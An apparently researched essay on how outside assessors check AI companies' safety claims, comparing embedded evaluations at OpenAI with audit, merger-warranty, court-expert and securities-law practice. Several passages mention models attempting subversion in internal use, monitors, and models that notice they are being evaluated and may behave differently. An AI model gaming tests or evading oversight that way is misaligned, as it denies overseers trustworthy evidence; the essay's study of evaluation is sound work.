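Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms, which make a useful comparison with those of the August investigation.

| Question | METR and Redwood, August 2026 | Transluce, from December 2026 |
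|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | OpenAI invited them | OpenAI approves each member of staff |
| Who pays? | No fee, about $400,000 of free model use | No fee, OpenAI covers computing |
| Who sets the scope? | OpenAI set the dates | The two agreed on a six-week review of selected tests |
| What can they see? | About 1,300 transcripts, and the agents' messages | A few models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
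| Who grants more access? | OpenAI, which did so twice | OpenAI, case by case |
| Who edits? | The researchers, after OpenAI's feedback | Transluce |
| What can OpenAI keep out? | Non-public information | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What happens next? | No commitment described | Both intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 |

The restriction on internal-only models is the most serious. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI hasn't released but can't publish results about it, so the public will learn nothing from this pilot about the models that Apollo considers most in need of outside scrutiny. Transluce will send an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which means somebody above the company's managers will see those results. It will also publish what access it requested and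 what OpenAI declined.

Under an unusual rule that Apollo negotiated, it can't publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is hard to check because only OpenAI knows its reasons.

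Goodfire plays a different kind of role because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz writes that this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may find and fix real problems, but a reader shouldn't count it as an independent check on OpenAI's claims.

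Critics objected mainly that the access falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She called interviews important because employees "help you find your blind spots". Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation until OpenAI fired him, described Altman's promise as an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly walking back. He knows what outsiders need to see, but he isn't a neutral witness because OpenAI recently dismissed him. Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, which supports his criticism.

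OpenAI responded that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. The lack of standards explains why OpenAI had to improvise terms, but there were no standards when Altman made his promise either.

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote publicly that OpenAI was treating the audit's whole scope as "one part of one model's training", according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI initially planned to give. He said the assessors had the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could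 ask for more. Neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

Outsiders can't tell who is right about the negotiations, but they can check the pilot's scope against the claims. Records of one training run could show whether that run rewarded subversion. They can't show that no model has attempted subversion during internal use, because that claim covers every model and every use. Nightingale predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Companies almost never say this in their own test reports, and it would still be useful here because it would stop OpenAI from citing the pilot as evidence for all four claims.

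### The conditions evaluators ask for

Evaluators had tried to set standards before any of these agreements. On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) called for meaningful independence with full editorial control, several evaluators with differing expertise, transparency about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and access equivalent to that of the company's highly privileged employees. Under these conditions, evaluators shouldn't take payment that depends on their findings or have other significant business with the company. Companies could still redact, but only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.

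More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI. Some signatories run organisations that want this access, so the letter is partly a bargaining position. But the conditions would also serve readers, because they would make an unfavourable report easier to publish.

OpenAI's agreements do fairly well against the letter on payment and openness about the terms, but fall short on access and limits to redaction. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic would be a problem under a strict reading of the ban on other significant business.

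The letter recommends AEF-1, the forum's standard listing minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. Evaluators use its checklist to state who controlled what. METR has applied it to its own work, and Transluce will use it to document the OpenAI pilot. A checklist helps readers compare assessments because they can see when an assessor has left out an awkward answer.

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who writes about the AI industry's influence on science, doubts that the forum's members are independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traces links between AI companies, billionaires who invest in them, the charities those billionaires fund, and the evaluators those charities support. Staff move between all of these. He asks whether anybody would call the organisations independent if oil companies had the same arrangement.

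*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the AEF-1 checklist because it asks whether an assessor's staff work for the company "simultaneously", which misses someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it. Scientific journals usually ask about recent years, and PNAS asks about the previous 48 months. The paper gives the example of METR's November assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job while the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". METR disclosed the talks in its own write-up, but the checklist had no place for them.

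Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 forbids the company under assessment from controlling the assessor, but doesn't expressly forbid its competitors from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now working inside OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake that Anthropic still holds. He doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and nothing public shows that it does.

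The loopholes look real, but a few more questions about past jobs, job offers and family ties would close most of them. Future access is a harder problem, because no checklist can stop an assessor from wondering whether the company will invite her back, and Wijk and colleagues' footnote shows that such thoughts do affect drafting.

The funding argument is less straightforward. Bak-Coleman shows that the ties exist, but not that they changed any finding. Many of the charities he names fund this work because they worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, which might push evaluators towards alarming results. If so, their alarming reports should count for somewhat less, while a reassuring result from them is stronger evidence than one from a neutral assessor. Investors' money might push evaluators towards flattering results. A reader who knows about both kinds of funding can at least consider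 which way a particular finding might be biased.

### AI Assurance Levels

The conditions describe how an assessor should work, but a reader also needs to know how much confidence to place in the assessor's findings. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for this, called AI Assurance Levels. Higher levels require more access and more time, and leave less for the auditor to take on trust.

- Level 1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system, with some non-public information. Brundage and colleagues treat it as roughly the best of current practice. In the triage case, an auditor would spend a few weeks with version 3.2 and some internal records. The hospital could conclude that a competent outsider had looked for certain problems in that version and reported what she found, provided the company's information was honest.
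- Level 2 gives the auditor more internal information, covers the company's practices as well as the system, and relies less on what staff say. The hospital could be moderately confident that the company really does review its misses every week. A company determined to fool the auditor might still succeed.
- Level 3 demands deeper and longer-lasting access, so that the auditor can confirm most things for herself. The hospital could rely on the result with high confidence, and a company would find it hard to hide a major problem.
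- Level 4 is continuous verification designed to withstand deliberate deception. A reader who doesn't trust the company at all could rely on it, and so could a rival government checking compliance with a treaty.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Levels 3 and 4 will need methods that nobody has fully worked out yet.

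The levels grade the audit, so a damning report can still be level 4. A level is best read alongside the answers to the eight questions, because it doesn't measure the auditor's neutrality. The August investigation lasted six days and covered one incident, so it looks like level 1, though with unusually good data. Apollo's pilot has some features of level 2, such as interviews and training records, but the auditor still has to take a good deal on trust if OpenAI chooses both the staff and the material.

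METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows another way to move up the scale. Several companies gave METR their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report. It designed the exercise to run periodically instead of following product releases, so a company can't time the assessment to look its best. But METR could disclose non-public information only with the companies' approval.

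### The allegations against Delve

An auditor can also fail by never doing the work. In March 2026, TechCrunch reported allegations against Delve, a start-up that uses AI to help companies prepare for security and privacy audits. Before trusting a supplier with their data, customers often want a SOC 2 report, which is an outside accountant's report on the supplier's security controls.

An anonymous writer, who claimed to work at a former client, accused Delve of falsely convincing hundreds of customers that they met the rules. The writer alleged that Delve had produced evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place, and had written the auditors' conclusions in advance, which audit firms then rubber-stamped.

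Delve said the post was misleading and contained inaccurate claims. It said its software collects information and gives it to auditors, and that only independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports. Customers can use their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. Delve described the supposedly fake evidence as templates, which other compliance platforms also offer. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, parted ways with it in April.

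TechCrunch reported these claims as allegations and didn't establish that they were true. If they were, each customer would hold a report signed by an outside accountant who took no orders from the customer and had no stake in its business. The report would look like third-party evidence, but its real author would be a company that earns money when customers pass. Delve's defence depends on the auditors having reached their own conclusions.

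A buyer can test this by asking the auditor for details no template could supply, such as the dates she tested a control, the sample she drew and the exceptions she found. If an auditor found no exceptions at any of several hundred young companies, that would be suspicious for the same reason as the Gujarat readings that clustered just under the legal limit.

### Choosing an assessor that neither side controls

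Other fields have found ways to stop an interested party from choosing who judges it. Each method has someone other than the company decide one or more of the eight questions.

US federal judges can appoint their own expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The judge can ask both sides for nominations but can choose someone else, provided the expert agrees to serve. The expert must tell both sides what she finds, and either side can question her before and during the trial. In most civil cases the parties pay her in shares that the judge sets, so her fee doesn't depend on pleasing either of them. Both sides can still call their own experts. The judge also decides whether to tell the jurors that the court appointed her, since they might defer to her too readily.

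Judges rarely appoint their own experts. In a survey that Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging published for the Federal Judicial Center in 1993, only about one in five federal trial judges had ever done so. Many were reluctant to interfere with the parties' control of their own evidence. The best-known example came soon afterwards, when Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists to assess whether silicone breast implants caused immune system diseases. They reported in 1998 that the evidence didn't support a link. The women's lawyers later objected that one of the four had had financial dealings with a manufacturer while serving, but the judge let the report stand.

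A judge appoints an expert only after somebody has sued, but the UK's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review much earlier. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it can require a bank or other regulated firm to commission a report from a "skilled person", usually a consultancy or law firm, or commission the report itself. The regulated firm pays either way, but the regulator must nominate or approve the reviewer and decides what the report will cover. The reviewer's contract must allow direct communication with the regulator, so the firm can't use confidentiality to prevent it.

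The public may not see what an outside review finds. A section 166 review criticised how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses, but the regulator published only a summary. A parliamentary committee released the full report in February 2018. A regulator that has supervised a firm for years can have its own reasons to avoid publicity.

An AI regulator could copy the scheme with few changes. It could order a review of a developer's test environments at the developer's expense, choose the reviewer and set the questions. The White House Accord provides for none of these powers.

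Where no regulator is involved, the two sides can choose the assessor together. English civil courts can order the parties to share a single joint expert, and if they can't agree on one, the court can pick from their list. Some arbitrations let each side strike names from a list, and a contract can use the same method. Suppose the triage company and the hospital list five laboratories that they both consider competent, and both know which are lenient and which are strict. The hospital strikes the most lenient and the company strikes the strictest. They do the same with the remaining three, which leaves the middle laboratory. Neither side gets its favourite or can complain that the other chose the assessor.

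Joint selection of an assessor works only if the two sides have opposed interests. A developer and a customer who both want a deal to go through may agree on a laboratory that asks few questions, and the patients who bear the risk have no say in the choice.

Random assignment, as in the Gujarat reform, stops companies from choosing their own assessor. Suppose that of four laboratories, three pass 20% of bad products and one passes 80%, while all four pass 90% of good ones. A hospital is 70% confident that a product is good before it is tested. If companies choose the laboratory, those with bad products will all go to the lenient one, and a pass should raise the hospital's confidence only to 72%. If a lottery assigns the laboratory, bad products will pass 35% of the time on average, and a pass should raise confidence to 86%. Leniency also no longer brings a laboratory extra customers.

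After the financial crisis, the US Senate backed a similar reform for credit rating agencies. Banks had chosen and paid the agencies that gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities, so in May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a board assign the agency for each new security of this type. Congress replaced the plan with a study before the bill became law, and the regulator never adopted the plan. The agencies had argued that assignment would reduce their incentive to do good work, since a poor agency would get as many ratings as a good one. The Gujarat reform dealt with that problem by re-checking the auditors' readings and paying more for accurate ones.

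A lottery for AI assessors also needs enough qualified organisations to draw from. Only a handful can currently examine a frontier model's training, and some have ties to the model's developer or to a rival. A lottery among Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would sometimes send OpenAI an assessor in which Anthropic has invested, or one that OpenAI has tried to buy. Whoever runs the lottery would have to exclude assessors with such conflicts first, which is hard without the fuller disclosures that Bak-Coleman wants.

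## How do buyers of AI companies treat the seller's assurances?

A company that wants to buy the triage business can hire its own assessor and choose the questions, which few customers of AI companies can do. But the seller has run the software for years, and the buyer may get only a few weeks with it. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses second-hand cars to show how such a gap in knowledge can prevent good sales.

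Say 100 AI triage companies are for sale, half worth $100 million to a buyer and half worth $40 million. The owner of a good one would accept at least $90 million, and the owner of a bad one at least $30 million. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer no more than the average, $70 million, so the owners of the good companies don't sell. Knowing this, buyers offer $40 million at most. For each good company that goes unsold, the two sides lose a $10 million gain they could have shared. Honest sellers therefore have a reason to accept terms that would be expensive for a dishonest seller.

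The buyer first carries out its own investigation, called due diligence. In the purchase contract, the seller then gives warranties, which are statements about the business that it must pay for if they are false (American contracts call them "representations and warranties"). It lists the exceptions in a disclosure schedule. It may also give an indemnity, a promise to cover particular losses, and leave part of the price in escrow, where a neutral party holds it for a year or so in case the buyer has a claim.

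### What a test is worth to the buyer

A hospital group would pay $100 million for the triage company if it were sure the claimed miss rate was correct. But it thinks there is a 15% chance the claim is false, in which case it would lose $30 million on repairs and patients' lawsuits. The expected loss is $4.5 million, so it should pay at most $95.5 million.

The group then runs the software on its own old records. This test catches 75% of false claims and wrongly fails 5% of true ones. In 10,000 deals like this one, 8,500 claims would be true, and 8,075 of those would pass. Of the 1,500 false claims, 375 would also pass. About 4.4% of the 8,450 passes would therefore be wrong, and the expected loss after a pass is $1.3 million.

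| What the group knows | Chance that the claim is false | Expected loss | Most it should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller's word | 15% | $4.5 million | $95.5 million |
| Its own test, passed | 4.4% | $1.3 million | $98.7 million |
| Its own test, failed | 73% | $21.8 million | $78.2 million |
| A lenient laboratory's test, passed | 12% | $3.7 million | $96.3 million |

The lenient laboratory in the last row catches only 25% of false claims. The figures are calculated with Bayes' rule, and the least certain of them is the 15%, which is the group's guess. If the group had started at 30%, a pass on its own test would have left a 10% chance that the claim was false and an expected loss of $3.0 million.

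The group gains from the test only if it can act on the result. If the seller insists on $95.5 million, the group can buy after a pass and walk away after a fail, and having that option is worth about $2.7 million on average. If the group has already promised to buy at a fixed price, the test helps it estimate the risk but saves it no money.

### Reports the seller commissioned

Sellers often commission their own assessment and show it to every bidder, which saves bidders from each paying for the same work. In Europe this is called vendor due diligence. But the seller chooses the author, who usually lets bidders read the report only if they agree not to sue over it. The winning bidder may then get a reliance letter, in which the author accepts liability to that bidder, normally up to a fixed amount.

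Without such a letter, a buyer may have no claim against the author. In the English case *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Caparo had bought an electronics company whose accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, and alleged that the company had actually lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed no duty to an investor who used the accounts to decide what to buy. In New York, Judge Benjamin Cardozo had worried in *Ultramares v Touche* (1931) about accountants facing liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Some other American states give more protection to buyers whom the accountant knew about.

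Liability also gives the author a reason to be strict. Suppose the seller's laboratory would be lenient if it had nothing to lose, but would test as hard as the hospital group if a mistake could cost it $10 million. With the letter, a pass then adds $3.2 million to what the group should pay, compared with $0.8 million without it. Capping the laboratory's liability at its fee would have much less effect.

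A buyer can still use a report that comes without a reliance letter, by rerunning some of the raw results or looking closely at what the author left out. But it shouldn't raise its offer much because of the report's conclusion.

### Warranties about AI

Buyers have started to ask for warranties written for AI. According to a summary in State of AI's *AI as a Valuation Factor*, the law firm Skadden reported in 2026 that buyers now expect warranties on rights to training data, the accuracy of models, dependence on outside suppliers and compliance with AI rules. Mondaq's *M&AI*, an article for deal lawyers, recommends a warranty that the company's AI systems comply with the law, including privacy and consumer protection laws.

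A separate warranty on training data makes sense because a buyer can inherit large liabilities with a model. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. A buyer can also lose the model itself. In 2021, the FTC made the photo app company Everalbum delete models it had developed with users' photos. Testing how well the software works wouldn't reveal either problem.

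The wording of a performance warranty determines who bears the risk of an honest mistake. If a seller warrants that "the software misses fewer than 1 urgent case in 100 at the hospitals listed in Schedule 4", it is liable if the figure is wrong, whatever it believed. Under a warranty that "to the seller's knowledge, the software has no material defects", it is liable only if it knew of a defect. A seller can satisfy the second version by never testing, so a buyer who accepts it has more reason to test the software itself.

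The disclosure schedule, which lists exceptions to the seller's warranties, gives the seller a reason to admit problems. The triage company loses nothing by leaving its software's poor performance at rural hospitals off a sales page. In a deal, it risks breaching its warranty if it doesn't list the problem in the schedule, and once it has listed the problem, the buyer can't claim for it. The schedule is therefore often the most believable document the seller produces, but the seller only has to list problems that the warranty covers.

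Standard warranty wording goes out of date quickly. *Addressing AI Risks in Merger and Acquisition Transactions*, by the American law firm Haynes Boone, notes that warranties drafted even a year ago tended to treat any use of AI as a risk the seller should disclose. Almost every business now uses AI tools for drafting and data analysis, and the firm thinks it may be more revealing to ask why a company doesn't. If the seller's disclosure schedule lists forty office programs, a buyer could easily miss the one system that ranks patients.

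Contracts also have to deal with changes made after the buyer's tests. Skadden describes terms that bar the seller from materially changing its models' design or datasets between signing and closing, when ownership passes. These terms keep the test results relevant to the product the buyer gets.

### Who pays if a warranty is false

If the hospital group's contract puts $10 million in escrow, and the group discovers a false claim in time, its loss falls from $30 million to $20 million. After a pass on the group's own test, the escrow cuts the expected loss from $1.3 million to about $0.9 million. It also makes the warranty better evidence, because the seller has $10 million to lose.

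SRS Acquiom's *M&A Insights* (2025) reports that 92% of purchases of private companies had an escrow or another source of money for claims after closing. SRS Acquiom sells escrow services, so it has an interest in the practice, but it also has the contracts needed to calculate the figure.

Insurance has changed how much the seller puts at risk. A warranty insurer pays the buyer if a warranty turns out to be false. According to Compute Law Blog, an unsigned site whose figures are a rough guide at best, premiums in 2025 ran from 2.5% to 4% of the maximum payout, or $250,000 to $400,000 on a $10 million policy. The policy doesn't cover the first part of a loss, which would be around $500,000 on a $100 million deal.

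The law firm Seyfarth's *2025 Middle Market M&A SurveyBook* found that escrows and limits on the seller's liability are typically "drastically lower" in insured deals. In some of these deals, the seller's warranties end at closing and the insurer is the buyer's main or only source of compensation. *Private M&A Deal Trends to Watch* (2026), by the Canadian law firm Fasken, summarizes SRS Acquiom's study of more than 2,300 deals and still describes the effect of insurance on indemnities as profound.

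Warranty insurance protects the buyer's money but weakens the seller's warranty as evidence. A seller risking $500,000 can sign a doubtful warranty far more comfortably than one risking $10 million. The insurer partly makes up for this by asking its own questions, because it will pay if the answers are wrong.

Mondaq's article reports that insurers have begun to investigate the AI of companies being sold, and that AI exclusions are starting to appear in their policies. An exclusion might mean that the underwriter reviewed the company's training data and was concerned by it, or only that the underwriter excludes AI from every policy because it can't price the risk. The buyer should find out which, because the first would be a serious warning about the company.

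If an insurance policy excludes a risk, the buyer can ask the seller to cover it. Kennedys, a law firm that works for insurers, describes in *Negotiating transaction documents in 2026* how the policy can pay first while the seller remains liable under a limited indemnity for what the policy excludes, sometimes including problems found in due diligence. The seller's cover for those problems matters because insurers normally won't pay for a problem the buyer's team knew about before closing. A hospital group whose test fails therefore can't normally buy the company and claim on the policy for that failure.

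### JPMorgan and Frank

In 2021, JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, paid $175 million for Frank, a company that helped students apply for financial aid. The bank wanted to sell those students accounts. Frank's founder, Charlie Javice, claimed about 4.25 million customers. According to MEXC News' *Charlie Javice sentencing for defrauding bank* (2025), a repost of a CNBC report, Frank had fewer than 300,000.

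The bank asked for proof. Javice told an employee to invent millions of customers, and when he refused, she had a data scientist do it. According to prosecutors, she then gave the invented list to an outside data company that both sides had agreed on, which confirmed that it had more than 4.25 million rows. The company was independent and its count was correct, but it had not checked whether the people on the list existed.

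A small random sample would have exposed the fraud. If the data company had tried to contact 20 people from the list, it should have found only one or two real customers. It could have done this without showing the bank any names, which would have addressed concerns about students' privacy. The bank ran such a test only after the purchase, when it emailed about 400,000 people on a list from Frank. The bank said only 28% of the messages arrived.

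CNBC reported that the bank was eager to beat rival bidders and failed to confirm how many students Frank had served. In September 2021, the bank told CNBC that the figure was more than 5 million, publicly repeating a claim it had good reason to doubt.

A jury convicted Javice and Olivier Amar, Frank's growth chief, in March 2025. The judge sentenced her to 85 months in prison and him to 68, and later refused them a new trial, according to Finance News Network's *Judge Rejects Javice's Bid to Overturn Fraud*. Javice has appealed. The judge ordered about $287 million in restitution, but the bank is unlikely to recover most of it.

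Five years on, JPMorgan has recovered very little of its money despite a criminal conviction, and it has even had to pay for the defence. A Delaware court ordered it to advance more than $20 million in disputed legal fees to Javice and Amar. In September 2026 the bank asked for a pause because it might never get the money back (Rutz 2026, *JPMorgan Seeks Stay Of $20M Javice, Amar Fee Order*). It is also trying to recover $45 million from three of Frank's investors, who told the court in November that it had waived those claims (Law360, *JPMorgan Can't Reclaim $45M For Frank Fraud, Investors Say*).

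### HP and Autonomy

Hewlett-Packard bought the British software company Autonomy for $11.1 billion in 2011 and wrote down Autonomy's value by $8.8 billion the next year. Hewlett-Packard accused Autonomy's managers of inflating its sales. In 2022 the High Court in London found the chief executive, Mike Lynch, and the finance chief, Sushovan Hussain, liable for fraud. Among other things, Autonomy had sold computer hardware at a loss while presenting itself as a pure software business.

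Autonomy was listed on the London Stock Exchange, so HP bought it from thousands of shareholders who gave no warranties. HP had limited access to Autonomy's internal records and relied heavily on its published accounts. Deloitte, the auditor, had approved those accounts, and in 2020 the UK's accounting regulator fined the firm £15 million over the audits.

HP had to pursue Autonomy's former directors indirectly, because English law lets shareholders sue a listed company over misleading reports but not its directors. HP's buying vehicle sued Autonomy, which HP by then controlled and which admitted liability, and Autonomy sued its former directors. According to Mondaq's *Points Of Interest From The Autonomy Consequentials Judgment For Financial Institutions* (2026), this is the only claim under that law on misleading reports ever to go to trial.

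HP had claimed up to $5 billion, but in 2025 the court put the loss at about £646 million, or roughly $1 billion, before interest. It found that HP would still have bought Autonomy if it had known the true accounts, but at a lower price. The fraud accounted for about 9% of the price HP paid, and HP had to bear the rest of its loss itself. The hospital group would likewise bear the loss if it overpaid because it was too optimistic about the market for triage software.

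A San Francisco jury acquitted Lynch of criminal charges in 2024, two months before he died, according to City AM's *Mike Lynch estate blocked from appealing HPE damages ruling*. Hussain had been convicted in a separate trial. The American juries had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt, a stricter standard than the English civil court's.

HP's award, including interest and costs, has reached £920 million. In August 2026 the Court of Appeal let Lynch's estate challenge it on 4 of 14 grounds, and the case is expected to run into 2027, according to the Swedish news report *Slaget om 920 miljoner pund* (Colliander, 2026). By then HP will have waited more than 15 years, whereas an escrow would have paid out within two.

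### What Nate's investors couldn't see

Nate was a shopping app that promised to buy things from any online shop at a tap. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York and the Securities and Exchange Commission charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million. They allege that he said AI completed the purchases without people, when the software completed effectively none by itself and workers at a call centre in the Philippines made them instead. They also allege that he kept the real automation rate from most staff and called it a trade secret. The evidence for these allegations comes from the prosecutors themselves.

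An investor who tried Nate's shopping app would have received the shoes she ordered, but this would have been weak evidence for the claim that made Nate valuable, which was about how it filled orders. An order was almost equally likely to succeed whether software or a person placed it. Investors needed evidence that would differ between the two, such as payroll records, contractors' invoices and server logs. They could also have placed a thousand orders at once at three in the morning and timed them.

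The same applies to any AI company whose price depends on low labour costs. The triage company might have nurses quietly correcting its rankings before hospitals see them. Its stated miss rate would still be accurate, but a buyer who planned to sell the software to 500 more hospitals would need nurses for each one.

### Selling shares to the public

A small investor who buys shares in a public offering can't test the company's claims or negotiate a warranty. Instead, Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of those shares sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, had a material false statement when it took effect. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, and the company is liable even if it was careful. This is stricter than the FTC's rule that a company needs a reasonable basis for its advertising.

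The law treats a section differently if a named outside expert has certified it, as an auditor does with the accounts. The expert must agree in writing to be named and becomes liable for that section.

| Part of the filing | The company | Directors and underwriters | The expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own statements | Liable even if careful | Must show that they investigated and reasonably believed the statements | Not liable |
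| Section certified by an expert | Liable even if careful | Must show that they had no reasonable ground to doubt it | Must show that it investigated and reasonably believed the section |

Underwriters, the banks that sell a company's shares, may rely on an expert because someone qualified has taken on the risk of being wrong, much as a buyer may rely on a report that comes with a reliance letter. They can't rely on the company in the same way. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal court in New York held underwriters of a bowling-alley builder liable because they had accepted its managers' answers without checking them against its contracts and minutes. Even an expert's certificate isn't a complete defence, as another New York judge ruled in 2004 that WorldCom's underwriters couldn't rely on its audited accounts if there were warning signs that the accounts were wrong.

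Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all, under a registration statement that took effect on 18 November 2026. Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in its public filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which owns xAI and went public in June, had 38 pages of them.

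Some of those pages concern what the company's safety tests can prove. In a draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic warned that its models' awareness of being evaluated creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*. In the public filing, Anthropic describes decisions about whether a model is safe enough to release as judgement calls and doesn't guarantee that the safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It adds that some capabilities may be discovered only after release, in a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

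Risk factors deserve less weight than an admission against interest normally would, because lawyers include them to protect the company from lawsuits and investors expect them. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A company with excellent safeguards and one with poor safeguards would both write that they can't guarantee success, so that statement is almost no evidence of how good the safeguards are. The warning about models that notice when they are being tested is more informative because it identifies a specific weakness in test results. Anyone who reads Anthropic's system cards should keep it in mind.

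In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz argues that the company's warnings are too mild because it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to sound like a normal business. He could be right even though the section is long, since the company wants both legal protection and a high share price.

Courts give statements of belief some scrutiny too. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, told investors it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later sued over some of them. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion isn't false just because it proves wrong, but that it can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. An AI company that wrote "we believe our safeguards are effective" could be liable if its own testers had just told it the opposite.

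A developer could ask an outside evaluator to certify its safety results as an expert. Investors would then have someone besides the company to sue, which would give the evaluator a strong reason to be strict. But few evaluators could afford the liability. A nonprofit that takes no fee would accept liability in an $81 billion offering for its judgement about models that may behave differently when they detect a test. OpenAI doesn't plan to go public until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026), so it has time to find out whether any evaluator would agree, and on what terms.

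## When is a company's own assurance good evidence?

If few outside evaluators can afford to vouch for a developer's safety results, investors and customers will keep relying mainly on the developer's own tests. Those tests have advantages, because developers can see the data, code and training runs, and can test a model while they are still building it. Kumari writes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have in-house evaluations, which let staff find weaknesses during training and fix them before launch.

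Developers can also run far more tests. Suppose the triage software misreads one unusual record format, which affects 1 urgent patient in 1,000. A hospital that tries the software on 200 old cases has an 18% chance of including such a patient, while a company that runs 5,000 cases after every update has a 99% chance. An independent assessor who had only the hospital's 200 cases would probably miss the fault too.

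Some tests are also safer when the company runs them itself. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, rate the risk of leaks as lowest when employees do the audit inside the company's protected systems and highest when an outside firm does it. If the company shares less with the outside firm to reduce that risk, the firm's audit is less useful.

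Outside assessors are scarce, and they make mistakes. An assessor who has only a few days with an unfamiliar model may not see the best it can do, and may wrongly report that it can't do something dangerous. The developer's engineers are better placed to find out, but their knowledge helps a reader only if the company reports what they find.

### What companies report about themselves

Pollution regulators in the United States have tested whether companies will report their own violations. The Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, launched in 1995, reduces or waives fines for companies that find a violation through their own audits, report it within 21 days, fix it and take steps to prevent another. The company has to come forward before a regulator would probably have found the problem, so a disclosure prompted by an inspection doesn't count. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations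 between 1997 and 2003.

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, examined whether regulators could trust the facilities that came forward. They matched each one with facilities in the same industry that hadn't disclosed anything but had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. The resulting sample had 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed. They then compared how the two groups changed from two years before the disclosure to five years after it.

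| Change after disclosure, relative to matched facilities | All that disclosed | Clean record | Earlier violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental releases of toxic chemicals | −20% | −23% | −7%, could be chance |
| Clean Air Act inspections | −17% | −23% | No clear change |

Disclosure predicted fewer accidents mainly at facilities with clean records, and inspectors cut their visits to those facilities but not clearly to the others. The inspectors seem to have judged well which facilities to trust. The difference between the groups is less certain for accidents than for inspections, so facilities with earlier violations may also have improved a little. In a later article from this research, Toffel and Short (2011) conclude that the facilities that disclosed did improve and had earned the lighter scrutiny.

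The study has two weaknesses. Facilities were not randomly assigned to disclose, so a new manager who cared about safety might have both reported an old violation and replaced the leaking tanks. The accident figures also come from an inventory that the facilities fill in themselves, so a facility could have reported fewer accidents without having fewer. With fewer inspections, it was also less likely to be caught.

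Companies also choose which violations to disclose. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those that the EPA found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more often concerned failures to file reports. This is partly because the policy excludes violations that caused serious harm. But a regulator that treated the disclosures as a fair sample would have underestimated how serious the companies' violations were.

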